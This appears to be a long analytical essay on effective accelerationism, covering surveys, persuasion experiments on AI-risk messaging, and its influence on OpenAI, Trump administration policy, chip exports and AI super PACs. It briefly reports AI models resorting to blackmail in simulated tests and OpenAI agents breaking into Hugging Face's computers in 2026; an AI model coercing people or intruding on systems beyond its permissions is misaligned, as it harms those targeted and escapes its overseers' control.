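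Jokes make the movement's followers look more like everybody else. Take the earlier invented example, in which followers of e/acc give an average p(doom) of 2 per cent and other people give 12. If 40 per cent of those with "e/acc" in their profiles are joking and have ordinary views, the average for all of them is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 per cent.

The gap shrinks from ten points to six, though nobody's opinion has changed. Sincere accelerationists who don't use the label would shrink it further, because a researcher would count them among everybody else.

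Financial interests make it harder to judge whether accelerationists are sincere. The Standard remarks that they "also make their fortunes" on AI's success. Andreessen's firm funds AI companies, and Jensen Huang, who has opposed calls for a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of those companies use. An investor may praise rapid AI development because he has money in it, or he may have invested because he already believed in it, and his statements would be the same either way. Better evidence of sincerity would be a statement he made before he had anything to gain, or one that could cost him money.

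Accelerationists suspect their opponents of self-interest too. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, critics called him a hypocrite because his company builds the most advanced systems. The same month, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". A general slowdown would presumably cost both men revenue, which makes their statements somewhat more credible. But it might hurt their smaller rivals more, as accelerationists allege.

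Labels applied by other people are even less reliable. When OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, news reports described the dispute as one between effective altruists and accelerationists, with Altman on the accelerationist side. Truthdig pointed out that he had asked for government regulation and so still had "one foot in the AI safety camp". Since then, according to The New York Times, he has played down the need for caution and, in September 2026, agreed that development should slow. To anyone who had labelled him an accelerationist in 2023, that agreement would look like a conversion, but he may never have been an accelerationist.

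### How journalists draw the factions

Journalists sorted the same people in different ways in September 2026, when calls for a slowdown had made the debate front-page news:

- Texas Public Radio put effective accelerationists and the "tech right" under one heading. Both want AI to advance without regulation, but the tech right puts more emphasis on American dominance. Its examples of the tech right include Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.
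- The Standard set accelerationists against "doomers", with a cautious middle between them. It also mentioned LeCun alongside the accelerationists because he dismisses warnings of existential danger.
- Xataka described three tribes: rationalists who warn of disaster, effective altruists who pay to prevent it, and accelerationists.
- The New York Times sorted people by whether they wanted AI to slow down, wanted it to speed up, stood in between or had changed position.

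The last approach is easier for reporters to check, because it depends on what someone has asked for rather than on their ideology. But it groups together everyone who wants faster development, whether they believe in a duty to accelerate or only expect to profit.

Using low concern about risk as a criterion groups LeCun with the accelerationists, even though he believes in gradual progress. Texas Public Radio partly avoids this problem by creating a separate faction for people who regard AI as a normal technology and reject both utopian and dystopian accounts of it. These people may worry little about extinction without wanting AI development to speed up.

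### How many accelerationists are there?

In 2026 Grace questioned whether accelerationism is much of a movement. She could name few notable members, and the three or so she had spoken to each had unusual views of their own. Some accelerationists seemed to hope that a superior AI would replace humanity, while others seemed to think AI would be too slow and unimpressive to be dangerous. She suspects that e/acc "barely exists" and persists because opponents are annoyed enough to talk about it, journalists want someone to balance the AI safety side, and trolls enjoy playing the villain. A recent documentary, *The AI Doc*, gave Verdon perhaps more screen time than any other optimist.

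Grace's evidence is thin because someone who works on AI risk is unlikely to meet a typical sample of its opponents, and three conversations are too few to show how many others exist. Her readers also disagreed with one another. One recalled large e/acc gatherings in London that no longer take place. Another thought that many people in technology hold accelerationist views without using the name, and are less visible because they don't spend hours on forums explaining why AI is good.

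Both readers could be right, since one was counting people who identify with the movement and the other was counting people who share its opinions. Verdon's account had 67,100 followers in late 2023, according to Santiago Cortés, but that number includes journalists, opponents and people who enjoyed the jokes. The Standard calls the accelerationist ethos widespread in Silicon Valley but gives no figure. The three surveys of AI researchers give only upper limits, of 16 to 29 per cent, on how common the view is in that profession. Nobody knows how many people think that moving fast is a duty and that restraint is the main danger.

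### Influence without numbers

An ideology can matter without many declared followers if the people who hold it are powerful. Xataka argues this about all three of the tribes it describes, whose few members are in decision-making positions. A view held by only a hundred people could affect how fast AI develops if those people run AI companies, fund them or advise a president. Surveys of the public would miss them almost entirely.

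In *Mikroskopijna elita chce przejąć władzę nad światem. Politolog o ciemnym oświeceniu*, an article on the Polish news site Interia, the political scientist Michał Zabdyr-Jamróz makes a similar point about the Dark Enlightenment, a related anti-democratic philosophy that Nick Land helped to found. He expects it to remain a niche view with no party of its own, even though it appeals to some very powerful people in technology. But he also says it was tailored to those people's needs. If so, they may have adopted it because it justified what they already wanted. The ideology would still be important because they are powerful, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had changed their minds.

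The same caution applies to accelerationism. Andreessen and Sacks are influential, but that doesn't mean accelerationist ideas influenced them. A small following among powerful people is consistent with persuasion, selection or legitimation. Grace's account of the journalists suggests another way accelerationism could shape opinion, with even fewer believers. If producers looking for an optimist keep choosing Verdon, viewers may come to think that anyone with high hopes for AI must oppose every attempt to slow it down, and not realize that some optimists, like Ana, want rules.

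## What experiments on persuasion show

Unlike a survey, an experiment that randomly assigned people to read an accelerationist text or an unrelated one could separate persuasion from selection. One search of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web turned up no experiment of this kind. (Neither search looked specifically for experiments on the race with China, industry advertisements against regulation, or statements by party leaders and technology executives, so such studies may exist.)

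However, researchers have given people texts that praise AI or warn about it. Their results show how much a short text can shift opinions about AI, but not whether arguments against restraining AI have any effect of their own.

### Headlines about catastrophe and benefits

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments on the survey platform Prolific with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

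Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to see one of three sets of headlines, or none. Each set had five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The February participants said how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up several things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions.

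The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines, compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance, so they also corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Month | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
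| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Five headlines therefore raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the warnings had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but they fell only once, in May. The June result makes a large distraction effect unlikely. The estimated change was +0.11 points, and the published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.29, which allows for a fall of no more than about 0.2. In the University of Zurich's account of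 the research, Gilardi concluded that public debate about present and future dangers shouldn't be "either-or".

The headlines about AI's benefits are the closest thing here to an accelerationist message. Hoes and Gilardi chart each group's average ratings but don't state how much these headlines changed people's views of the danger, because their article is about distraction. In May they also asked about support for AI governance, but the article doesn't report the answers.

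Even a precise figure would not have settled whether accelerationism changes how people think about AI risk, because the headlines praised AI but didn't attack restraint. Someone who reads that AI has helped to discover a drug learns nothing about whether safety tests do more harm than good. Gilardi himself treats effective accelerationism as a separate narrative, which the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises as support for rapid development because the benefits outweigh "minimal" risks. None of the headlines in the experiments made that argument.

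### An optimistic politician

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer to an accelerationist message by combining praise for AI with a political programme. Their discussion paper, which has not yet gone through peer review, describes a preregistered experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none:

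- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points. The pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0. Pessimism may be more persuasive than optimism on this subject, but the difference in size between the two effects is borderline statistically significant.

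The optimistic statement had an effect only among people who had earlier said they were pessimistic about what AI would do to jobs. Because these people disagreed with the statement, selection can't explain the result. This is the best evidence so far that a message in favour of AI can persuade people.

The optimistic statement changed the arguments people gave more than it changed their views on intervention. Battiston and colleagues asked everyone for two arguments for or against intervention, and people who had read the statement were 8.3 percentage points more likely to give a pro-market argument. The share who wanted intervention changed by about a third as much. Many people seem to have picked up the argument without changing their position, which resembles legitimation. But they may only have repeated what they had read, since they had to answer questions about the statement correctly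 before continuing.

The optimistic statement did not turn people against rules either. On the next screen, participants chose the policies they favoured from a list of nine. Those who had read the optimistic statement were 3.3 points more likely to choose tax credits for innovation. They were also slightly more likely to choose stronger regulation or the break-up of large technology companies, though this increase could be chance. "Intervention" evidently covers help for AI as well as limits on it, so the fall of 2.6 points does not measure opposition to limits.

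Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. They point out that much had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election. The follow-up was also too small to provide much evidence on whether the effect of the optimistic statement lasted. If people from each group returned at the same rate, the comparison with the control group has a margin of error of nearly five points, so it could have missed an effect of 2.6 points that had lasted in full. The effect of the pessimistic statement most likely faded, because it was large enough that the follow-up would probably have detected it if it had lasted.

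All of this concerns jobs and the economy. Battiston and colleagues did not ask people about their p(doom), and a politician's promise of new jobs gives them no reason to revise it.

### Seven pages of warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as "how they think", changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans with no background in computer science each read a packet of seven or eight pages explaining either chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of the packets described the systems in human terms, and the other half described them as tools that people use.

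The choice of words made little or no difference, which suggests that calling AI a tool won't calm people by itself. Hou and colleagues did not test Andreessen's argument that AI has no wants.

Another 97 people read a packet that the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included the packet to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

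On a five-point scale, the Doomsday readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their faith in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. It was more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing.

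The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive because the questions changed after the reading. The earlier questions covered fairly mild claims, such as whether AI can influence people's opinions. The later ones covered stronger claims, such as whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later claims were harder to accept. A comparison with the people who read the ordinary explanations avoids this problem, since everyone answered the same questions. The averages below combine the four groups that read explanations.

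| Average change after reading | Doomsday readers | Readers of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is better) | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Faith in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Belief that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.54 |

The Doomsday readers ended up about 0.4 points more worried about losing control than the other readers, and half a point more negative on the other two questions. These are large changes for one sitting. The comparison is slightly less clean than a fully randomised one, because Hou and colleagues dropped people who failed a reading test, which removed 3 per cent of the Doomsday readers but about 10 per cent of the rest.

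The Doomsday readers did not change their minds about whether AI will replace human workers, a topic that the warnings were not about. If the readers had only wanted to please the researchers, or if their mood had darkened, they might have become more pessimistic about everything. A change limited to the topics of the text looks more like persuasion.

Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, and the loss of faith in testing could push policy views in either direction. Someone who stops believing that tests make AI safe might want a ban, or might decide that regulators can't do anything useful. The researchers also asked all their questions on the same day, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

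### Have extinction warnings reached the public?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners' warnings to the public about extinction have done little good over several years. They want people to demand tighter rules, and think campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk.

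Part of their case comes from polls and internet searches. In polls, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI has stayed around 60 per cent. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, but searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

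They suggest three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend their existing outlook when the reminders are unavoidable. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself rapidly feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is difficult with a machine takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

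This ranking can't show that warnings of extinction fail. One of the six themes had to come last, even if all six would have persuaded people to contact their representatives. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a control group that saw no messages, and they did not ask whether anyone's beliefs had changed. A person can be convinced that AI might cause extinction and still find a message about their children more likely to make them sign a petition.

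Polls have a similar weakness. Concern that stays level at 60 per cent might have fallen without the warnings, for example because people were getting used to AI or had heard accelerationist arguments. The trend also depends on the question asked. Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI in daily life rose between April 2023 and the summer of 2024.

The experiments contradict the idea that people's defences stop warnings from working, since Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Hou and colleagues' packet both changed beliefs about danger. But the participants were paid to read, and Hou and colleagues tested theirs on what they had read. At home, the same people could have stopped reading at the first mention of death. Trippenbach and colleagues may therefore be right that the warnings don't reach many people, but if they mean that the warnings don't convince people who read them, they may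 be wrong.

The same limit applies to accelerationist writing. The Manifesto is long and most people haven't read it, so an experiment that pays participants to read it would exaggerate its effect on the public.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, interest groups and officials largely decide the policy. If so, accelerationists may not need to persuade the public, as long as it continues to care more about other issues.

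### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test needs three randomly assigned groups. The first would read a text unrelated to AI. The second would read about AI's benefits, such as new medicines and higher productivity. The third would read the same text on benefits plus the case against restraint: that delay leads to deaths, that rules protect large companies from competitors, and that China will take the lead if others slow down.

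Comparing people who read the benefits text with people who read the unrelated text would measure the effect of techno-optimism, and comparing readers of the two AI texts would measure what accelerationism adds to it. The researchers could make the texts equally long by padding the shorter one with material on another subject. Padding it with an explanation of how AI works could skew the results, because people who read Hou and colleagues' explanations came to think slightly better of AI.

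The added passages should not say how likely a catastrophe is. The experiment could then help answer the question of cause and effect that the surveys left open. If the case against restraint still lowered people's estimates of that likelihood, that would suggest that views on policy can shape beliefs about risk. If it reduced only their support for restraint, they would have accepted the policy argument without changing their beliefs about risk. A separate version with the toaster argument could test whether accelerationists can lower people's p(doom) directly.

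Researchers would need to measure both beliefs about risk and policy preferences. For risk, they could ask people for the percentage chance that AI causes a catastrophe by a given year. For policy, they could borrow a method from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that asked people to choose between two invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether their purpose was to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because people choose between whole proposals, researchers can work out how much weight they give to safety without asking them to agree with a slogan.

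An accelerationist who rejects all regulation would still have to pick one of the two proposals. The survey therefore also asked how strongly people supported or opposed each one, and the experiment would need that question too.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two group averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.960 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar, the true difference, d, has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. So

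d = (1.960 + 0.842) × √(2/n),

which gives

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ d².

To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, n must be 15.7 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group and 4,710 in total. If people's estimates of a catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this experiment could detect a change of two points. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it could detect a change of five points.

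Effects may well be smaller than that. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points, or 0.054 standard deviations, and reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 5,350 people per group. Field's reading test with AI experts had about 22 participants per passage. Testing two main outcomes instead of one, with a stricter threshold for each, would raise the basic figure from 1,570 to about 1,900.

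Researchers would need fewer people if they also asked for their views before the reading. In the Annenberg polls, people's expectations of AI in spring correlated at .64 with their expectations in summer. If answers before and after the reading were as closely related, adjusting for each person's first answer would cut the number needed to 59 per cent (1 − .64²), or about 930 per group. But some people stick to an answer once they have given it.

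Measuring the effect again some weeks later pushes the required sample size back up, because not everyone returns. If 70 per cent did, each group would have to start with about 2,240 people to finish with 1,570. Battiston and colleagues' follow-up included only 26 per cent of their original participants, and at that rate each group would have to start with about 6,000. The researchers would also have to check whether people who disliked the accelerationist text were more likely to drop out.

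A study of this size would be informative even if it found no effect. With 1,570 people in each group at the end, the margin of error would be about 0.07 standard deviations, or 1.4 points on the estimates of a catastrophe. A result close to zero would mean that reading the accelerationist case once had moved the average estimate by less than 1.5 points in either direction.

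## The record of influence on companies and governments

Executive orders, campaign filings, votes and resignations are the main evidence on whether accelerationism has influenced the people who make decisions about AI. Accelerationists' approval of a decision doesn't prove they influenced it, because people often welcome decisions they had nothing to do with.

### Four tests for a documentary record

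A record supports a claim of influence if it passes four tests:

- Order: the idea was in circulation before the decision, and the decision-maker did not already hold it.
- Contact: the decision-maker read or heard the idea, or employed someone who held it.
- Reasons: the decision-maker justified the decision with arguments characteristic of the idea.
- Rival causes: profit, party and rivalry with China would probably not have led to the same decision anyway.

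By 2025 almost anyone working on American technology policy could have come across accelerationist arguments, so contact alone proves little. Reasons can be more informative, depending on how distinctive they are. By Bayes' rule,

odds of influence after seeing a reason = odds before × (chance of that reason if influenced ÷ chance of it if not).

In this example with invented numbers, an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that accelerationism did or didn't influence an official. The official then says that America must beat China. If 90 per cent of influenced officials and 75 per cent of others might say this, the odds of influence rise by a factor of only 1.2, which takes the probability from 50 to about 55 per cent. If the official instead calls delay a form of murder, which 20 per cent of influenced officials and 1 per cent of others might do, the probability rises from 50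 to about 95 per cent.

Even then, the official may have used the phrase to legitimize a decision already made. The most useful cases are therefore those in which an idea and a person's interests would lead to different decisions.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to effective altruism, lost their seats, and many observers concluded that accelerationists had won.

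The stated reasons for Altman's dismissal don't suggest that accelerationism played a part, although the board dismissed him a month after Andreessen published his Manifesto. The board did not mention the pace of development at the time. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about safety or pace. OpenAI commissioned the review and wrote the summary, so it isn't a neutral source, but nothing the board said when it dismissed Altman contradicts it on this point.

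Money is enough to explain the employees' revolt, without ideology. Many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. Others may have been loyal to him or angry at a board that gave them almost no explanation.

Accelerationists may still have gained from the crisis. It removed two people who might have voted for restraint from a board that could impose it, and it gave other directors a reason to hesitate before dismissing a popular chief executive. But these gains would have come even if no one at OpenAI had read any accelerationist writing.

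### Federal policy since 2025

Contact with government is easiest to show in Donald Trump's second administration. In December 2024 he chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser, or "czar", on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, joined as an adviser on AI. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he shaped the administration's AI action plan.

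It is harder to show that accelerationism came before the policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev saw accelerationist rhetoric in Trump's 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. But in February 2019, three years before e/acc began, Trump signed an order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the government to reduce barriers to testing and deploying the technology. Trump had held much of this view for years when Sacks and Krishnan joined him.

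The administration's campaign against state AI laws was newer. When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption. The dates below come from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
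| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and denied some broadband money to those with "onerous" AI laws | Colorado replaced its law before a court ruled |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 2026 | A proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that federal regulation overrides conflicting laws like Colorado's | The FTC asked for comments, and critics said it had no such power |
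| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers | One of its two authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

Colorado looks like the campaign's clearest success. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. But Polis had voiced reservations when he signed the original law, so he may have needed little pressure. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though an industry group had asked him to veto it.

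The arguments for preemption were mostly ordinary business arguments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, used its own assumptions to estimate that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's head said at a December 2026 debate that conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Trade groups make this argument about many kinds of regulation, so it is weak evidence that accelerationism was the source.

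Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, used a more distinctive argument. He warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would serve as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Andreessen makes the same point with his Baptists and Bootleggers. But the FTC enforces competition law, and its chairman would look for this behaviour in any industry. Ferguson also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, which an accelerationist is unlikely to have asked for.

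### Investments, China and chips

Financial interest could explain much of the administration's policy. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) argues that Sacks, who had extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, steered policy in the industry's favor. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government. Sacks's investments gave him a motive, but they do not show that he acted on it.

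Computer chips are a better test, because competing with China and protecting American companies' profits call for different policies. Anyone who thinks the greatest danger is Chinese dominance, as Andreessen does, has a strong reason to keep advanced chips out of China. Yet Sacks presided over looser limits on selling them there, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

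Supporters of the sales have argued that selling to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on American hardware. The strategy is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States can't spare a few months for caution. Profit explains the sales more simply than fear of China does.

The chip sales cast doubt on the race with China as a motive, but they are weaker evidence against accelerationism itself. Jezos and bayeslord want intelligence to spread as fast as possible, and their argument from physics doesn't require it to be American. An official who shared their view could consistently have approved the sales, so the decisions leave open whether officials believe in speed for its own sake.

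Sacks left his post in March 2026 to co-chair a council of science advisers, and Krishnan announced in June that he was leaving too. The attempts to override state laws continued without them. That suggests the policy did not depend only on what two advisers believed, though they may have set a direction that others followed.

### What local officials thought

Party politics is another rival explanation, and a survey of politicians shows how it could work. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

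| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. Over the same period, officials became gloomier about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37 per cent expected a good effect and 35 per cent a bad one. In 2023, the figures were 22 and 55 per cent.

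Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of the risks and benefits, but differed much more over what to do about them. A Republican official could evidently oppose a rule without thinking AI was any safer than a Democrat did, so general distrust of regulation may be enough to explain why a Republican administration opposes AI regulation.

The survey can't show how accelerationism affected these officials' views, because the first wave took place around the time Verdon announced the movement and the second ended months before the Manifesto appeared. It does show that local politicians were moving towards regulation before then.

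Since then, Republicans haven't always followed the administration on this issue. Nearly all of the party's senators joined the 99–1 vote against the moratorium. In June 2026, members of both parties proposed suspending state rules for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, has criticised the proposal, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

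### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 to elect politicians who favour light federal regulation of AI. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. The network raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

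*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the network's main donors. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Joe Lonsdale, the investor who has promoted e/acc, also donated. Andreessen and Lonsdale had publicly praised acceleration before the network existed, and so before they gave it money.

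A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the following totals, counted when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

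| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of the 48 each had a 97 per cent chance of winning without any help, and the other eight had a 30 per cent chance. The expected number of winners would be

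40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.30 = 41.2,

almost exactly the number who won. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the network could have achieved its record without changing a single result. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Most of the competitive candidates that Leading the Future backed lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which summarised reporting by WIRED.

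The network's best-known victory came in June, when Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. His allies had outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so the industry's money can't be the whole explanation. The defeat may still have frightened other politicians. Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticises the industry, said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. A lawmaker who kept quiet out of fear would be acting differently without having changed their mind about the danger.

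The victory also hurt the network's fundraising. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### Did the money change politicians' minds?

Politicians who accepted the network's help didn't necessarily adopt its views. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

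Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, before his primary in June 2026. In July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would limit state AI laws. This timing makes him seem a better example of influence, but Leading the Future selected him for what he had already done. In Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), it explains that it was supporting "proven legislative champions" on AI.

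Voters moved away from Leading the Future. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) records an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats, some of whom had campaigned against technology companies, won both houses of Congress. AI was one of many issues, and the party might have won without it, but nothing in the result suggests that accelerationists had persuaded the electorate.

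The donors may not have needed to persuade it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats, and the president can veto any that pass. A spokesman for Leading the Future noted the 60-vote requirement after the election. Opponents of regulation need only 41 senators to block binding federal rules, whatever those senators' reasons.

### How firmly leaders held to speed in 2026

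In July 2026, many of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei called for slower progress, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement among the major companies, though other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, but pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

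Company leaders quickly endorsed restraint in response to the break-in, which suggests that their support for speed was conditional. But such statements are easy to make, and the companies' actions were more mixed.

Anthropic took the clearest step. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a six- to twelve-month lead.

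The delay is small by another measure. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that stops completely for six weeks of the year and works at double speed for the other 46 still makes as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old rate. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not stop completely, because its smaller research projects continued.

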